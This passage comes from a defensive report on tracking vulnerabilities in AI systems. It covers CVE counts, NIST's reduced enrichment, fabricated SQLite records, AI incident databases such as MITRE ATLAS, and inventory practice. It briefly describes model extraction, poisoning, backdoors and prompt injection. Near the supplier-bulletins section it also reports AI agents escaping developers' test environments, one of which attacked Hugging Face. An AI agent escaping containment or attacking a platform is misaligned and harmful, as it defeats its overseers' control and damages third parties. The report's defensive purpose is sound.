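Trend Micro's 2025 figure was up 34.6% on the previous year, which implies about 1,580 records in 2024. *The AI Factor*, from Black Kite, a company that rates suppliers' security, puts the 2025 figure at 4.42% of all published vulnerabilities. Maugeri's share of 1.57% would have produced only about 760 records in a year of that size, so Trend Micro's definition of AI-related must be much wider than Maugeri's. Trend Micro's report highlights servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting language models to tools. Most flaws in such servers probably have the same causes as flaws in other network software.

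Expel's method starts from a list of vendors. That is convenient for a monitoring company, but a list of AI vendors can bring in bugs that have nothing to do with a model, and it can leave out AI features in other companies' products. Proofpoint sells email security, so the best-documented case of model extraction in the CVE list could easily fall outside such a count. (Expel found evidence of exploitation for only a small share of the records it tracks.)

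Fluency Security, by contrast, used a very narrow definition. It searched the NVD for flaws in AI frameworks and their implementations and excluded most secondary products, such as WordPress plugins with AI features. It found four cases from 2024, all involving prompt injection. The definition leaves out much of what an organisation installs, so the low count is a poor guide to how much patching a team will have to do.

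The number of CVE records also reflects the decisions of numbering authorities as much as it reflects danger. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) argued that AI vulnerabilities are not different in kind from others, but acknowledged that individual ones are difficult to define. Two similar bypasses in the Strands package produced two records, while the weakness in gradient descent, which affects far more systems, produced none.

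A broad count such as Trend Micro's is more useful for planning patches, as long as it covers the products the organisation runs. Maugeri's 0.52% is the best available figure for judging how well the databases cover adversarial machine learning. None of the four figures is a count of attacks. A fall in Maugeri's percentage would not be reassuring either, because the adversarial share could shrink while the number of adversarial flaws grows, if AI tools keep finding more bugs in ordinary software. ITPro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026) cites a forecast of 96,000 CVE records for 2026.

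### What NIST stopped adding in April 2026

Even a published record is of little use to a scanner until somebody enriches it. NIST once aimed to analyse every CVE record in its database, but on 15 April 2026 it announced that it would enrich only records that met certain criteria (NIST, 2026).

The reason was the volume of submissions, which rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025 and was nearly a third higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year before. NIST's analysts enriched almost 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but were still falling behind. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," NIST's Harold Booth told a conference on the day of the announcement, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). AI tools are not the only cause of the growth. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability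 flood* examined monthly counts since 2017 and found that growth accelerated in October 2022, before AI tools could have had much to do with it.

Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) lists the three groups that now have priority:

- flaws in the KEV catalogue, CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited
- flaws in software that the US federal government uses
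- flaws in "critical software" as Executive Order 14028 defines it, which includes identity and access systems, operating systems and container environments

All other records still appear in the database, but with the status "Lowest Priority - not scheduled for immediate enrichment". NIST also moved its backlog of unenriched records published before 1 March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category, and will consider them only as resources allow. NIST may therefore never analyze a 2025 flaw in an AI library. Anyone can email NIST to request enrichment of a particular record, which is worth doing for an important component, though NIST promises only to review the request.

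Two other changes affect records that do have data. NIST no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the numbering authority has supplied one, so for many products the only score will come from the company that made them. A Proofpoint customer, for instance, might have wanted a second opinion on the company's low score for its own flaw. NIST also now re-analyses a modified record only when it knows of a change that materially affects the enrichment. If a vendor extends the range of affected versions without announcing it, NIST's data could remain out of date.

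### Where AI libraries fall under the new policy

None of the priority groups explicitly includes AI software. A model server does not count as a container environment just because it runs inside a container. An agent toolkit would qualify if federal agencies use it, but outsiders usually can't check that. The KEV catalogue would bring a library into the first group only after attackers had exploited it. Many AI libraries will therefore probably fall into the lowest category, though this is an inference from the criteria and NIST has not said so.

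NIST's additions matter less if the numbering authority has already filled in the record. For one GitLab record that GCVE lists under prompt injection, GitLab supplied a standard product name, the address of the source code and a limit on the affected versions (those before 19.2.8). CISA added its own assessment on 14 October 2026. A scanner can match that record even if NIST never reviews it. The Strands Agents record also gives a clear version limit. By contrast, the original record for Proofpoint's spam filter had no product or version filled in, so it would be useless to a scanner without NIST's additions.

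These two records suggest that the diligence of the numbering authority matters more than NIST's priority groups. But they come from GitLab and Amazon, large companies with staff who handle vulnerabilities, so they are weak evidence about the many small open-source projects that a typical AI installation depends on. A team can test its own exposure by checking whether the latest CVE records for its ten or twenty most important AI libraries contain a usable product name and version range.

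CISA fills part of the gap. According to NIST, the NVD has also displayed severity scores and weakness types from CISA's Vulnrichment project since July 2024, so a record without a NIST score may have one from CISA or the vendor. However, the arrangement doesn't cover product names, and the additions are missing from the NVD's older data files. A scanner that still reads those files will miss scores that appear on the website.

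### What a scanner does with an incomplete record

Gaps in a record cause different errors, and the most dangerous ones produce no visible warning.

| Problem in the record | Likely result |
|---|---|
| No product name | The scanner finds no match, and an affected machine looks clean |
| Product name but no version range | The scanner flags every version or none, depending on its settings |
| Wrong or inconsistent product name | The scanner flags unaffected software, or misses affected software |
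| No severity score | A rule that opens tickets only above a certain score ignores the flaw |

A team should find out how its scanner treats a blank score. If the scanner converts it to zero, a serious flaw goes to the bottom of the list. Treating the score as unknown and sending the record to a person is safer for AI components, though it takes more work.

At the July forum, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat described how inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to connect a flaw in an open-source component to the products that contain it. The resulting false matches mean people have to check by hand. Olandt recommended package URLs, which are short identifiers that give a package's origin, name and often its version. People whose inventories use them can search an advisory source directly, without first guessing which standard product name NIST might have chosen. NIST is also revising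 its own naming scheme, according to its *Shaping the NVD for the Future*.

### How far package databases fill the gap

Most open-source AI libraries come as packages, mainly for Python and JavaScript, so databases organised by package are a natural supplement to the NVD.

The GitHub Advisory Database lists flaws by package name and version range. GitHub's staff review some entries, and others are imported from the NVD without their review. GitHub's automatic dependency alerts use only the reviewed entries, so a flaw listed on the website may not trigger an alert for a project that has it. OSV, a database and record format that Google started, combines GitHub's advisories with those of other open-source communities. Its format gives exact package names and versions, so it is very well suited to checking a list of installed Python libraries.

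The European Union Vulnerability Database, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, combines CVE records with other public sources and assigns its own identifiers. It gives European organisations a second place to look if a US service fails, but much of its content comes from the same sources as the NVD's. It is separate from GCVE.

For AI libraries, GitHub and OSV can supply much of the information that NIST no longer adds. They help far less with hosted services such as Copilot, commercial products such as Proofpoint's filter, and models that an organisation trained for itself, because there is no package to look up. Package databases also have no established way to record a backdoor in published model weights, unless someone treats the model as a package with affected versions. They therefore improve coverage of conventional flaws in AI software but add little coverage of adversarial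 threats.

Vulnerability databases copy from one another, so a mistake at the source can appear in all of them. Agreement among them is therefore not independent confirmation.

### Invented records that reached the official database

In July 2026, a new GitHub account published 55 vulnerability advisories within days, and the reported flaws received CVE identifiers. Six concerned SQLite, a widely used database engine. SC Media reports that the other 49 concerned libraw, which reads photographs, and ESP32-audioI2S, an audio library for small devices. In *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, Berger (2026) concluded that 54 of the 55 advisories were fabricated, probably by a language model. The remaining one described a real bug, but its details were unverified.

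Berger works for JFrog, which sells software supply-chain security, but anyone can repeat the tests. JFrog's researchers downloaded the SQLite versions named in the advisories, checked the claims against the source code, and built each version in an isolated environment. They then ran the advisories' attack code with a tool that detects memory errors. None of it triggered the reported flaws.

The source code provided even stronger evidence against the records. CVE-2026-51302 attributed its flaw to a function that SQLite's developers added only in 2025, long after the version supposedly affected. CVE-2026-51296 cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that has 2,706 lines. According to CVE-2026-51303, version 3.51.3 fixed a flaw in a file that did not change between the two releases. JFrog also ran the text through an AI-writing detector. Such detectors make mistakes, but the records would be false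 whether or not AI wrote them.

The fake records nevertheless passed through several organisations. Red Hat first gave CVE-2026-51302, which describes a bug that does not exist, the maximum score of 10.0, then lowered it to 7.6, which is still a high rating. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, stresses that the fake records reached the US government's official database. Berger writes that the NVD rated them critical and that CISA agreed, whereas SC Media attributes the enrichment to CISA. NVD pages display CISA's scores, so readers can easily mistake one assessment for two.

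Berger says this happened because nobody in the process had to reproduce the bug. MITRE's public form does not properly verify who submits a report, and organisations that handle the report later can add scores and product names without testing the claim. SQLite's creator, Richard Hipp, said on the SQLite User Forum (2026) that MITRE had not tried to contact the developers. The false records were gone by 4 August, and Hipp credited objections from several other parties.

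SQLite is not AI software, and the case does not show how many false records concern AI libraries. But the same intake process handles records for those libraries, and many of their maintainers have less experience disputing a record than SQLite's developers do. A false record can also mislead an AI agent that a security team uses to write patches. Berger warns that such an agent may try to repair code that doesn't exist and make unnecessary changes.

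An engineer can make the most useful checks in a few minutes, before anyone starts an emergency patch:

- Look for the flaw on the maintainer's own security page.
- Look for a link to the code change that fixed it.
- Confirm that the function, file and line numbers exist in the affected version.
- Compare the version range in the record with the one in the description.

A failed check is a reason to ask the maintainer rather than close the ticket, because real flaws sometimes have poor records, as the Proofpoint flaw does.

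### Rising volume and the attempts to improve quality

On the day Berger published, the CVE Program held its forum on AI tools that find vulnerabilities. More than 700 people from 70 countries had registered. In a live survey, participants strongly agreed that AI had increased their workload, and some described getting at least ten times as many reports as before. They complained of duplicates, false positives and bugs with no effect on security. Several said that obviously bad reports were disappearing because false ones now often looked professional. Berger's check of functions and line numbers is therefore more useful than judging a report by its writing style.

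The survey is weak evidence about the whole field because participants chose to attend a forum on this subject, nearly half of them handled incoming reports, and the organisers called the poll a beta test. Some speakers also objected to the gloomy tone. Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued that the CVE Program exists to name flaws, and that the list is growing partly because more organisations are reporting flaws that previously went unrecorded. His colleague Ben Edwards pointed out that people still have to review a finding before it becomes a record, so a surge in discoveries does not pass straight into the CVE list. The SQLite case suggests that this review can be very light.

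Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA told the forum that language models tend to overstate severity when asked for a score directly, and do better when they assess each component of the score against defined criteria. A team that uses a model to fill in missing scores should have it work component by component and have a person check the result. The forum reached no clear consensus on how far the CVE Program should change.

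The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out a six-month trial in which leading AI developers could assign identifiers to flaws they find. A person must validate each finding, a requirement the invented SQLite records would have failed. The company must also supply reproducible evidence, a weakness type, a link to the product's repository or download, and the most usable version information it can give.

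The AI company is not allowed to assign an identifier if the product's supplier is a numbering authority. Otherwise, the company must offer the supplier the choice of another authority, and may publish after 72 hours if no other authority has acted. 72 hours is short for volunteers who maintain a library in their spare time.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing provides AI models to researchers who look for software flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports an analysis of the project by Patrick Garrity of the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck. Anthropic had claimed 37,966 findings by early November, of which 7,349 appeared in its public register. Garrity counted 5,276 of these as valid and unique, 1,654 as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn. Maintainers had publicly fixed 217.

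Anthropic claims that 94.2% of its findings are true positives. That is very close to the share of register entries it has not withdrawn, so the figure may count duplicates as true. Counting duplicates would be defensible if the figure measures only whether the bugs are real, but maintainers still have to spend time on each one. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, examined 34 of his 45 reports and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities. Other maintainers may see better results, since curl is only one project and has been scrutinized unusually closely for years. The low number of fixes reflects maintainers' capacity more than the correctness of the findings.

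Even if the pilot works well, it will mostly add conventional software flaws to the CVE list, which could help teams that run AI libraries. The pilot does not change the assignment rules that keep many adversarial attacks off the list.

CISA and NIST are both working to improve the data's quality. CISA (2025) said the CVE Program had to move from an era of growth, in which it recruited more than 460 numbering authorities, to one focused on trust, responsiveness and data quality. A later CISA white paper covers governance, participation, infrastructure and the content of records. Cian Heasley of the consultancy Acumen Cyber told ITPro that the framework sets no deadlines or benchmarks for measuring CISA's progress.

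On 12 August 2026, NIST published a request for comments on modernising the NVD, with 30 questions, Poireault reports. According to ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026), several of them ask whether current identifiers, product names and severity scores are sufficient. NIST has also been building an AI tool called V-etalon to help with enrichment, and it invited the public to a September session on early results from an AI agent workflow at the NVD (*ITL AI Webinar*, 2026). Such a tool could restore product names to many neglected records, but it could also attach convincing product names to invented flaws unless it checks the claims against the code.

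Responses to the request propose more than automation. Nick Leiserson, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek propose four structural changes to rebuild the CVE system in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*. In ITPro's *‘The economics of vulnerability discovery have changed’*, Douglas McKee of the security company Rapid7 suggests that vendors, researchers and other qualified publishers should supply the enrichment while the NVD collects and standardises it. This would suit AI software, whose developers know their package names and versions better than NIST's analysts do, though it would leave small projects dependent on volunteers. Comments closed on 13 October, and NIST does not appear to have announced any resulting change by December 2026. The priority groups from April still determine which records its analysts complete first.

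## Sources that record attacks on models and data

Even complete and accurate CVE records would leave out most attacks that exploit what a model has learned. Those attacks are more likely to appear in a catalogue of techniques, an archive of AI incidents, a supplier's bulletin or a research paper. Few of these sources give a product name and version range, so a person usually has to read an entry and decide whether it applies.

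### Nine collections and what they hold

Bieringer and colleagues compared nine collections of AI flaws and incidents, with entry counts as of 25 June 2025. One collection consists of anonymous reports that co-author Kathrin Grosse had gathered in earlier research.

| Collection | Run by | Entries | Where entries come from | Machine-readable format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AIM | Government | Over 4,500 | Papers and media | CSV |
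| AIRD | Industry | Over 2,000 | Submissions | CSV |
| huntr | Industry | Over 1,500 | Submissions | None |
| AI Incident Database | Non-profit | Over 1,000 | Papers and media | CSV |
| Deepfake DB | Academia | 200 | Media | CSV |
| AVID | Non-profit | 53 | Papers and media | JSON |
| LVE | Academia | 36 | Papers, media and submissions | JSON |
| Grosse's collection | Academia | 32 | Anonymous reports | None |
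| MITRE ATLAS case studies | Government | 31 | Papers and media | JSON |

The totals can't be added together, because an entry may be a software bug, a news story or a laboratory experiment. Size is also a poor guide to usefulness. The OECD's collection, for example, covers every kind of harm involving AI, including cases with no attacker. AIRD is the only source that Bieringer and colleagues describe as covering only AI security. They list over 2,000 entries for it but say elsewhere that it has few incidents, perhaps because most of its entries are flaws that nobody has exploited.

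Five of the nine sources rely on papers and media reports, so they can't include unpublished attacks. Only AIRD, huntr and LVE contain cases that a reader can reproduce.

### MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS is the most useful general reference on attacks against AI systems. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary networks. ATLAS groups techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage, such as gaining access. Its case studies break particular attacks into steps and link these to techniques.

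MISP, an open-source platform for sharing threat intelligence, includes a copy of the ATLAS techniques. Its entry on replicating a model describes an attacker who queries a private model repeatedly, collects the answers and uses them as labels to train a copy offline. A team can use this entry to check whether it would notice one customer sending enough queries to train a copy of its model.

Since September 2025, each technique has also had a maturity grade, which MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines as the level of evidence behind its use. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. A team with little time can start with techniques graded above "feasible".

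MITRE writes ATLAS with outside contributors. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, thank 16 organisations for the latest phase of work, including Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Siemens. Security vendors also propose entries. Zenity, for example, contributed a technique in which intruders use AI service interfaces to stay hidden during a wider attack. This technique isn't an attack on a model, so a count of ATLAS techniques overstates the number of adversarial machine-learning attacks.

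The catalogue has grown quickly. MITRE ATLAS's *October 2021* (2021) lists 15 case studies. According to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, the September 2025 release had 66 techniques and 33 case studies, and the November release had 84 techniques and 42 case studies. MITRE then moved to monthly releases. Cunningham and Dotter report that the project phase ending in April 2026 added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. Some of these additions were probably already in the November totals, so adding them to those totals would count some entries twice.

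MITRE ATLAS's *atlas-data* (2021) provides the whole catalogue as one versioned YAML file, and MITRE also publishes it in STIX, a standard format for exchanging threat intelligence. A team can load the catalogue into a threat-intelligence platform, label alerts with technique identifiers and compare each release with the last.

However, a team can't learn from ATLAS whether a particular product is affected. ATLAS is mainly useful for reviewing a system against known attacks and choosing which ones to rehearse. MITRE has developed playbooks for imitating attacks, starting with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, and plans to publish the code. It has also begun issuing Rapid Response Reports on major AI security events, which are closer to advisories than anything else in ATLAS and are worth reading when they appear.

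### MITRE's incident-sharing scheme

MITRE also runs AI Incident Sharing. *Threat-Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024), from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID), describes it as a community of trusted contributors who exchange protected, anonymised data on real incidents. CTID compares it with the CVE Program and with ASIAS, a similar service in aviation. MITRE says the first version of the website opened in September 2024, after two years of incident sharing within the ATLAS community.

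Organisations write the entries themselves, so the scheme could include attacks that never reach the press. Bieringer and colleagues describe it as the only approach that focuses on AI security reporting. But participants receive the data in confidence, so outsiders can't tell how many incidents it holds or how often new ones are added. Anonymising an incident may also remove details that another organisation would need to check whether it has the same problem. A company that trains or operates its own models has good reason to apply to join, but a small team that only buys AI products will probably learn more from its suppliers.

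### AVID and the AI Incident Database

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) comes from the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, and volunteers submit its entries. Each entry has an identifier, a short description, references and labels from AVID's own taxonomy, and is available as machine-readable JSON. In their March 2026 study for the telecoms company Orange, Krawczyk and colleagues found 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports on the AVID website. The vulnerabilities all date from 2022 and 2023. Five of the reports are from 2022, three from 2023 and two from 2025.

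Bieringer and colleagues had counted 53 entries nine months earlier. The two teams may have counted differently, and neither total is evidence that the database is growing. Krawczyk and colleagues reasonably take the 2025 reports as a sign that AVID is still active, but two reports in a year are too few for a warning service. AVID is best used as an archive and a source of labels.

The AI Incident Database is much more active. By March 2026 it held 5,499 reports on 1,366 distinct incidents, according to a tracker that Krawczyk and colleagues cite. Community members submit reports, and the database groups those about the same event. Each entry has a title, description and date, and names the system, the organisation that deployed it and the people it allegedly harmed. Anyone can search the text or download the data. The database held over 1,000 incidents in June 2025, which suggests that it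 has since added at most about 45 a month, few enough for one person to skim.

Security teams need to find the attacks in a database that also records accidents. It has optional fields for details such as the attacker's intent and the cause of failure, but contributors often leave them blank, so filtering on those fields will miss relevant incidents. Searching for the names of the organisation's own suppliers and products should work better, because contributors almost always fill in the basic fields.

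### Huntr and CERT/CC

Huntr is a bounty programme that pays researchers for reproducible reports of flaws in AI software. Bieringer and colleagues found that it links to CVE records but has no machine-readable format. They classify its contents as security flaws, not AI security flaws, so a typical entry is more like the file-reading bug in a model server than a misread road sign. Because of the CVE links, many of these flaws should also reach a team through its package alerts. Reading huntr directly is most useful to a developer who builds on the affected frameworks and can judge a report before a fixed version comes out.

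CERT/CC publishes vulnerability notes as cases arise. Some, like the 2020 note on gradient descent, name no product. Scanners can't use these notes, so someone has to read them and list the systems they might affect.

CERT/CC also operates VINCE, a platform where researchers and vendors coordinate the disclosure of flaws. Since July 2026, VINCE has received selected reports from Gold Eagle, a US government clearinghouse for flaws found by AI, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). MeriTalk's *CISA Official* reports that Gold Eagle is preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, says that Gold Eagle does not replace existing disclosure programmes. Gold Eagle will probably produce many more warnings about ordinary code and very few about models.

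### Bulletins from suppliers

For most organisations, their own suppliers' bulletins are the most valuable source beyond CVE, because the supplier knows which product is affected and what the customer should do. AWS's Strands Agents bulletin named the versions that needed an upgrade, and Proofpoint's response to the extraction of its spam model described two settings that customers could change. Neither action would have been obvious from a technique in ATLAS.

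Some supplier bulletins have a CVE identifier and a machine-readable version range, and others are blog posts or emails to account holders. Suppliers publish them on no fixed schedule, so a team needs to subscribe to each supplier's bulletins with an address that several people monitor. The subscriptions should include any company that has added AI features to an older product, since it may announce a prompt-injection flaw in the same bulletin as its other security news.

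The main weakness of this source is that suppliers decide what to disclose and when. In November 2026, the broadcaster CNA reported in *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* that AI agents had broken out of their developers' test environments. It said that OpenAI and other companies often disclosed these events weeks or months later, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. A lack of new bulletins is therefore weak evidence that nothing has happened.

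One of those agents attacked Hugging Face, which published a notice about the breach in July 2026. Because the breach happened on a hosted platform, the notice had no CVE identifier for scanners to match.

A process that opens tickets only for CVE identifiers would miss such a notice, so somebody has to open a ticket by hand. The ticket should link to the notice and list the actions that the provider asks its users to take. The team then has to find out who in the organisation uses the platform, which is harder if researchers have opened accounts on their own.

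### Government guidance

Guidance documents are one of two sorts of government publication that a team might mistake for threat intelligence about models. They describe attacks and good practice in general terms. HSToday's *NSA's AISC Releases Joint Guidance on the Risks and Best Practices* describes one example, joint guidance led by the US National Security Agency's AI Security Center on protecting the data used to train and operate AI systems. Such documents appear irregularly, usually as PDFs, and don't list affected products. They are worth reading when a team designs or reviews its controls, but nobody needs to check for new ones every week.

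Agencies also issue alerts, but many with "AI" in the title are about attackers who use AI. On 30 November 2026, CISA warned about "agentic offensive frameworks", tools that use language models to automate stages of an intrusion. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* quotes CISA as saying that these tools don't change the attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they target. The alert is relevant to anyone with a network, but it doesn't cover adversarial machine learning because it contains nothing about attacks on an organisation's own models.

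CISA (2025) has also published a playbook for sharing information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities with its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership between government and industry. The playbook covers the voluntary process, the legal protections and what CISA does with a report. Partners would have to contribute regularly before anyone received much information through this process.

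### Where the AI sharing centre stands

An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) lets companies in one sector exchange warnings, including some they would not publish. In July 2025, the US AI Action Plan proposed one for AI security. Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the White House's cyber director would set up this AI-ISAC, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

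The federal AI information-sharing centre does not appear to have opened by December 2026, and a small team should not plan around it. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) quotes Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, who described an "ongoing policy dialogue" in February and knew of no date for completion.

It is also unclear who will lead the government's work. At its meeting on 12 November, the White House's AI task force was still discussing national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) noted that CISA was missing from public discussion of the group, and experts warned that its absence could hinder work with operators of critical infrastructure. By contrast, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure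 sector* (Johnson, 2026) described an August report that recommended designating AI as critical infrastructure, with CISA as the lead agency.

An organisation called AI-ISAC already exists, separate from the federal centre. It announced its launch in *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025), several months before Andersen described the federal centre as undecided. Before joining AI-ISAC, a team should ask who its members are and request a sample of recent warnings.

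*Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, published by the technology sector's IT-ISAC, argues for using existing ISACs. This is persuasive for organisations that buy AI, since a hospital is likely to learn more from other hospitals with the same diagnostic product than from a developer of language models. It is less persuasive for the developers, who need to exchange technical attack details that few members of a hospital or banking centre could use.

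Existing centres have AI projects, but these may not address attacks on models or data. The Center for Internet Security (2026) announced a pilot with OpenAI and the Multi-State ISAC, which serves state and local governments, to explore how AI can improve their defences. A member who wants warnings about poisoned models should ask its ISAC whether it distributes any.

Legal uncertainty discourages sharing in all these bodies. A 2015 US law protects companies that exchange information about digital threats, but CNA reported in November that the law was due to expire in December 2026. The Department of Homeland Security has also set up ANCHOR-CI, a new council for critical infrastructure. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* notes that the founding document omits the liability protections of the council that ANCHOR-CI replaced.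 Companies had relied on those protections to discuss incidents candidly.

### Which attack classes the sources cover

The table compares the sources by attack class. "Case by case" means the source records particular attacks or flaws, "technique only" means it names or describes the class in general, and "absent" means it does neither.

| Attack class | ATLAS | AVID | AI Incident Database | huntr | Supplier bulletins and CERT/CC notes | Government guidance |
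|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Case by case | Case by case | Case by case | Absent | Case by case | Technique only |
| Poisoning | Case by case | Technique only | Case by case | Absent | Absent | Technique only |
| Privacy attacks on training data | Technique only | Technique only | Absent | Absent | Absent | Technique only |
| Model extraction | Case by case | Technique only | Absent | Absent | Case by case | Technique only |
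| Direct prompt injection and misuse | Case by case | Absent | Case by case | Absent | Case by case | Technique only |
| Indirect prompt injection | Case by case | Absent | Case by case | Absent | Case by case | Technique only |
| Supply-chain attacks | Case by case | Case by case | Case by case | Case by case | Case by case | Technique only |

These marks are judgements, and a single entry could change a mark of "absent". ATLAS has the best-documented coverage. Its case studies include the attack on Proofpoint's spam model, the VirusTotal poisoning and an attack on antimalware neural networks. MITRE Engenuity (2024) also lists the poisoning of web-scale datasets and Morris II, a worm that attacks systems that retrieve documents for a language model, both from the project's early work.

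The marks for AVID follow its taxonomy, which has categories for adversarial examples, data poisoning, model inversion and model theft but none for prompt injection. Individual entries may still describe prompt injection. The huntr column follows Bieringer and colleagues' classification. Some government guidance, including the NIST taxonomy, mentions real cases, but only to illustrate a technique, and agencies don't add new cases as they occur.

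One documented incident is enough for a "case by case" mark, so the mark does not imply good coverage. ATLAS had only 42 case studies in November 2025. Krawczyk and colleagues consider ATLAS and the AI Incident Database the most mature collections in the field, but a study they cite drew only 89 real-world attack scenarios from the two combined.

The row for privacy attacks on training data has the fewest entries, followed by the rows for poisoning and model extraction. These attacks are hard to see. Someone working out whether a patient was in a training set sends queries that may look like any other customer's, and the patient never finds out. A copied model runs on the attacker's computers, so the owner may notice only a large bill for queries. A backdoor has no visible effect until the trigger appears. By contrast, a successful prompt injection often produces a strange answer that the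 user can photograph and post.

Victims who do notice an attack have little reason to report it. A company that announces the theft of its model may alarm customers and invite lawsuits, and unlike a software vendor, it has no patch to publicize. Grosse's collection was the only one of the nine built on anonymous reports. Its 32 reports suggest that some people will describe incidents if nobody can identify their employer.

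Compulsory reporting may not fill the gap. Bieringer and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act characterises incidents by their harm and impact, and does not require details of the security failure behind them. Draft standards for incident reporting build on an OECD format with 29 fields, none of which covers the attacker or the weakness exploited. A regulator could therefore learn from a complete report who was harmed by a poisoning attack, but not how to recognise a similar attack.

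Much of the remaining knowledge is only in research papers. Researchers have demonstrated membership inference, model extraction and backdoors many times, but a paper may test one model in a laboratory and name no product that a customer would recognise. Database editors then have to decide whether such a paper belongs in a collection of incidents. ATLAS's "Feasible" grade is a sensible solution because it allows a technique into the catalogue without implying that criminals use it.

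Prompt injection has the opposite problem: there are more examples than anyone can read. Researchers publish them in datasets that developers can use for testing, but the quality varies. Krawczyk and colleagues report an evaluation in which the security company HiddenLayer recommends a benchmark of 5,000 samples, 40% of them jailbreaks and the rest harmless. HiddenLayer advises against HackAPrompt, which has 602,000 samples but no labels showing which are attacks.

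### What to subscribe to

A small team that mainly buys AI products can cover the essentials in about an hour a week. A company that develops models needs about five hours, and at least one reader should understand how its models are trained. The times below are planning estimates for reading only, and a team should correct them after the first month.

| Source | What to look for | Small team, minutes a week | Model developer, minutes a week |
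|---|---|---|---|
| Package alerts for installed AI libraries | Flaws in the versions in use | 10 | 10 |
| Bulletins from all suppliers of models, cloud services and AI features | Fixes, changed settings and breach notices | 15 | 15 |
| CISA alerts and the KEV catalogue | Exploited flaws in the organisation's software | 10 | 10 |
| ATLAS monthly release | Techniques and cases that fit the organisation's systems | 15 | 30 |
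| The sector's existing ISAC | Warnings from similar organisations | 10 | 10 |
| CERT/CC notes | Weaknesses without a single vendor | – | 15 |
| huntr | Reports on frameworks the company builds on | – | 30 |
| AI Incident Database | Incidents involving similar models or uses | – | 30 |
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Attacks that victims have not made public | – | 30 |
| Research papers | New attacks on the types of model the company trains | – | 120 |
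| **Total** | | **60** | **300** |

A team outside the United States would normally add its national cybersecurity agency. A small team that can't follow every source should keep the supplier bulletins and package alerts, because these most often lead to action. It can read the ATLAS release a month late without much harm and search AVID only occasionally.

Research papers are the largest item in the developer's column. A paper may be the only warning of a privacy or poisoning attack, though managers may be tempted to remove papers from the list because they seldom produce a ticket. A developer can keep the reading manageable by following a few research groups for each type of model it trains and checking whether someone with a customer's existing access could carry out each new attack.

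Each subscription needs a named reader and a deputy. The organisation should also add the sources to the list of external organisations it keeps for SI-5, so that an assessor can compare the list with the attack classes the organisation's systems face. For example, a bank that trained its own fraud model will get warnings about its libraries from the small team's set, but very little about poisoning. It should also follow the research papers in the developer's column, even if it never sells a model.

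## Matching warnings to an inventory of models, data and software

A warning about a model server is useful only to a team that knows whether it runs that server, in which version and on which machines. Without an inventory, somebody has to ask every department that might have installed it and rely on people's memories. An inventory also saves work when a warning doesn't apply. According to CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written with agencies from 13 other countries, a team should be able to rule out a new flaw if the flawed component isn't on its list. This works only if the list is complete, because a team with gaps in its inventory will close some tickets about flaws that do affect it.

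A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, including the components inside other components. An AI bill of materials also lists models, datasets and the other parts an AI system depends on. CISA already took the view in 2023 that SBOMs should include AI models and their data, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026).

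### An insurer's claims assistant

A hypothetical insurer uses an AI system to help its staff handle claims. When a customer sends a letter and photographs, an image classifier labels the damage and flags photographs that look edited. The system searches a document index for the relevant policy terms and earlier letters, and a language model then summarises the claim and drafts a reply. The model can also call a tool that prepares a payment, which a claims handler must approve.

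The insurer runs an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, on its own servers. At busy times it also sends some requests to a hosted model. LiteLLM, a real open-source gateway, directs each request to the right model. The versions below are invented.

| Component | Version and fingerprint | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Base language model | Release 2, SHA-256 hash of each file | Public repository on Hugging Face |
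| `claims-summary` and `claims-letters` | Versions 4 and 2, SHA-256 hashes | The insurer's fine-tuned copies of the base model |
| Fine-tuning dataset | Snapshot of March 2026, SHA-256 hash | The insurer's past claims |
| Model server | 2.3 | Open-source project |
| LiteLLM gateway | 1.82.0 | PyPI, the public index of Python packages |
| Document index | Nightly snapshot | Policy terms and customers' letters |
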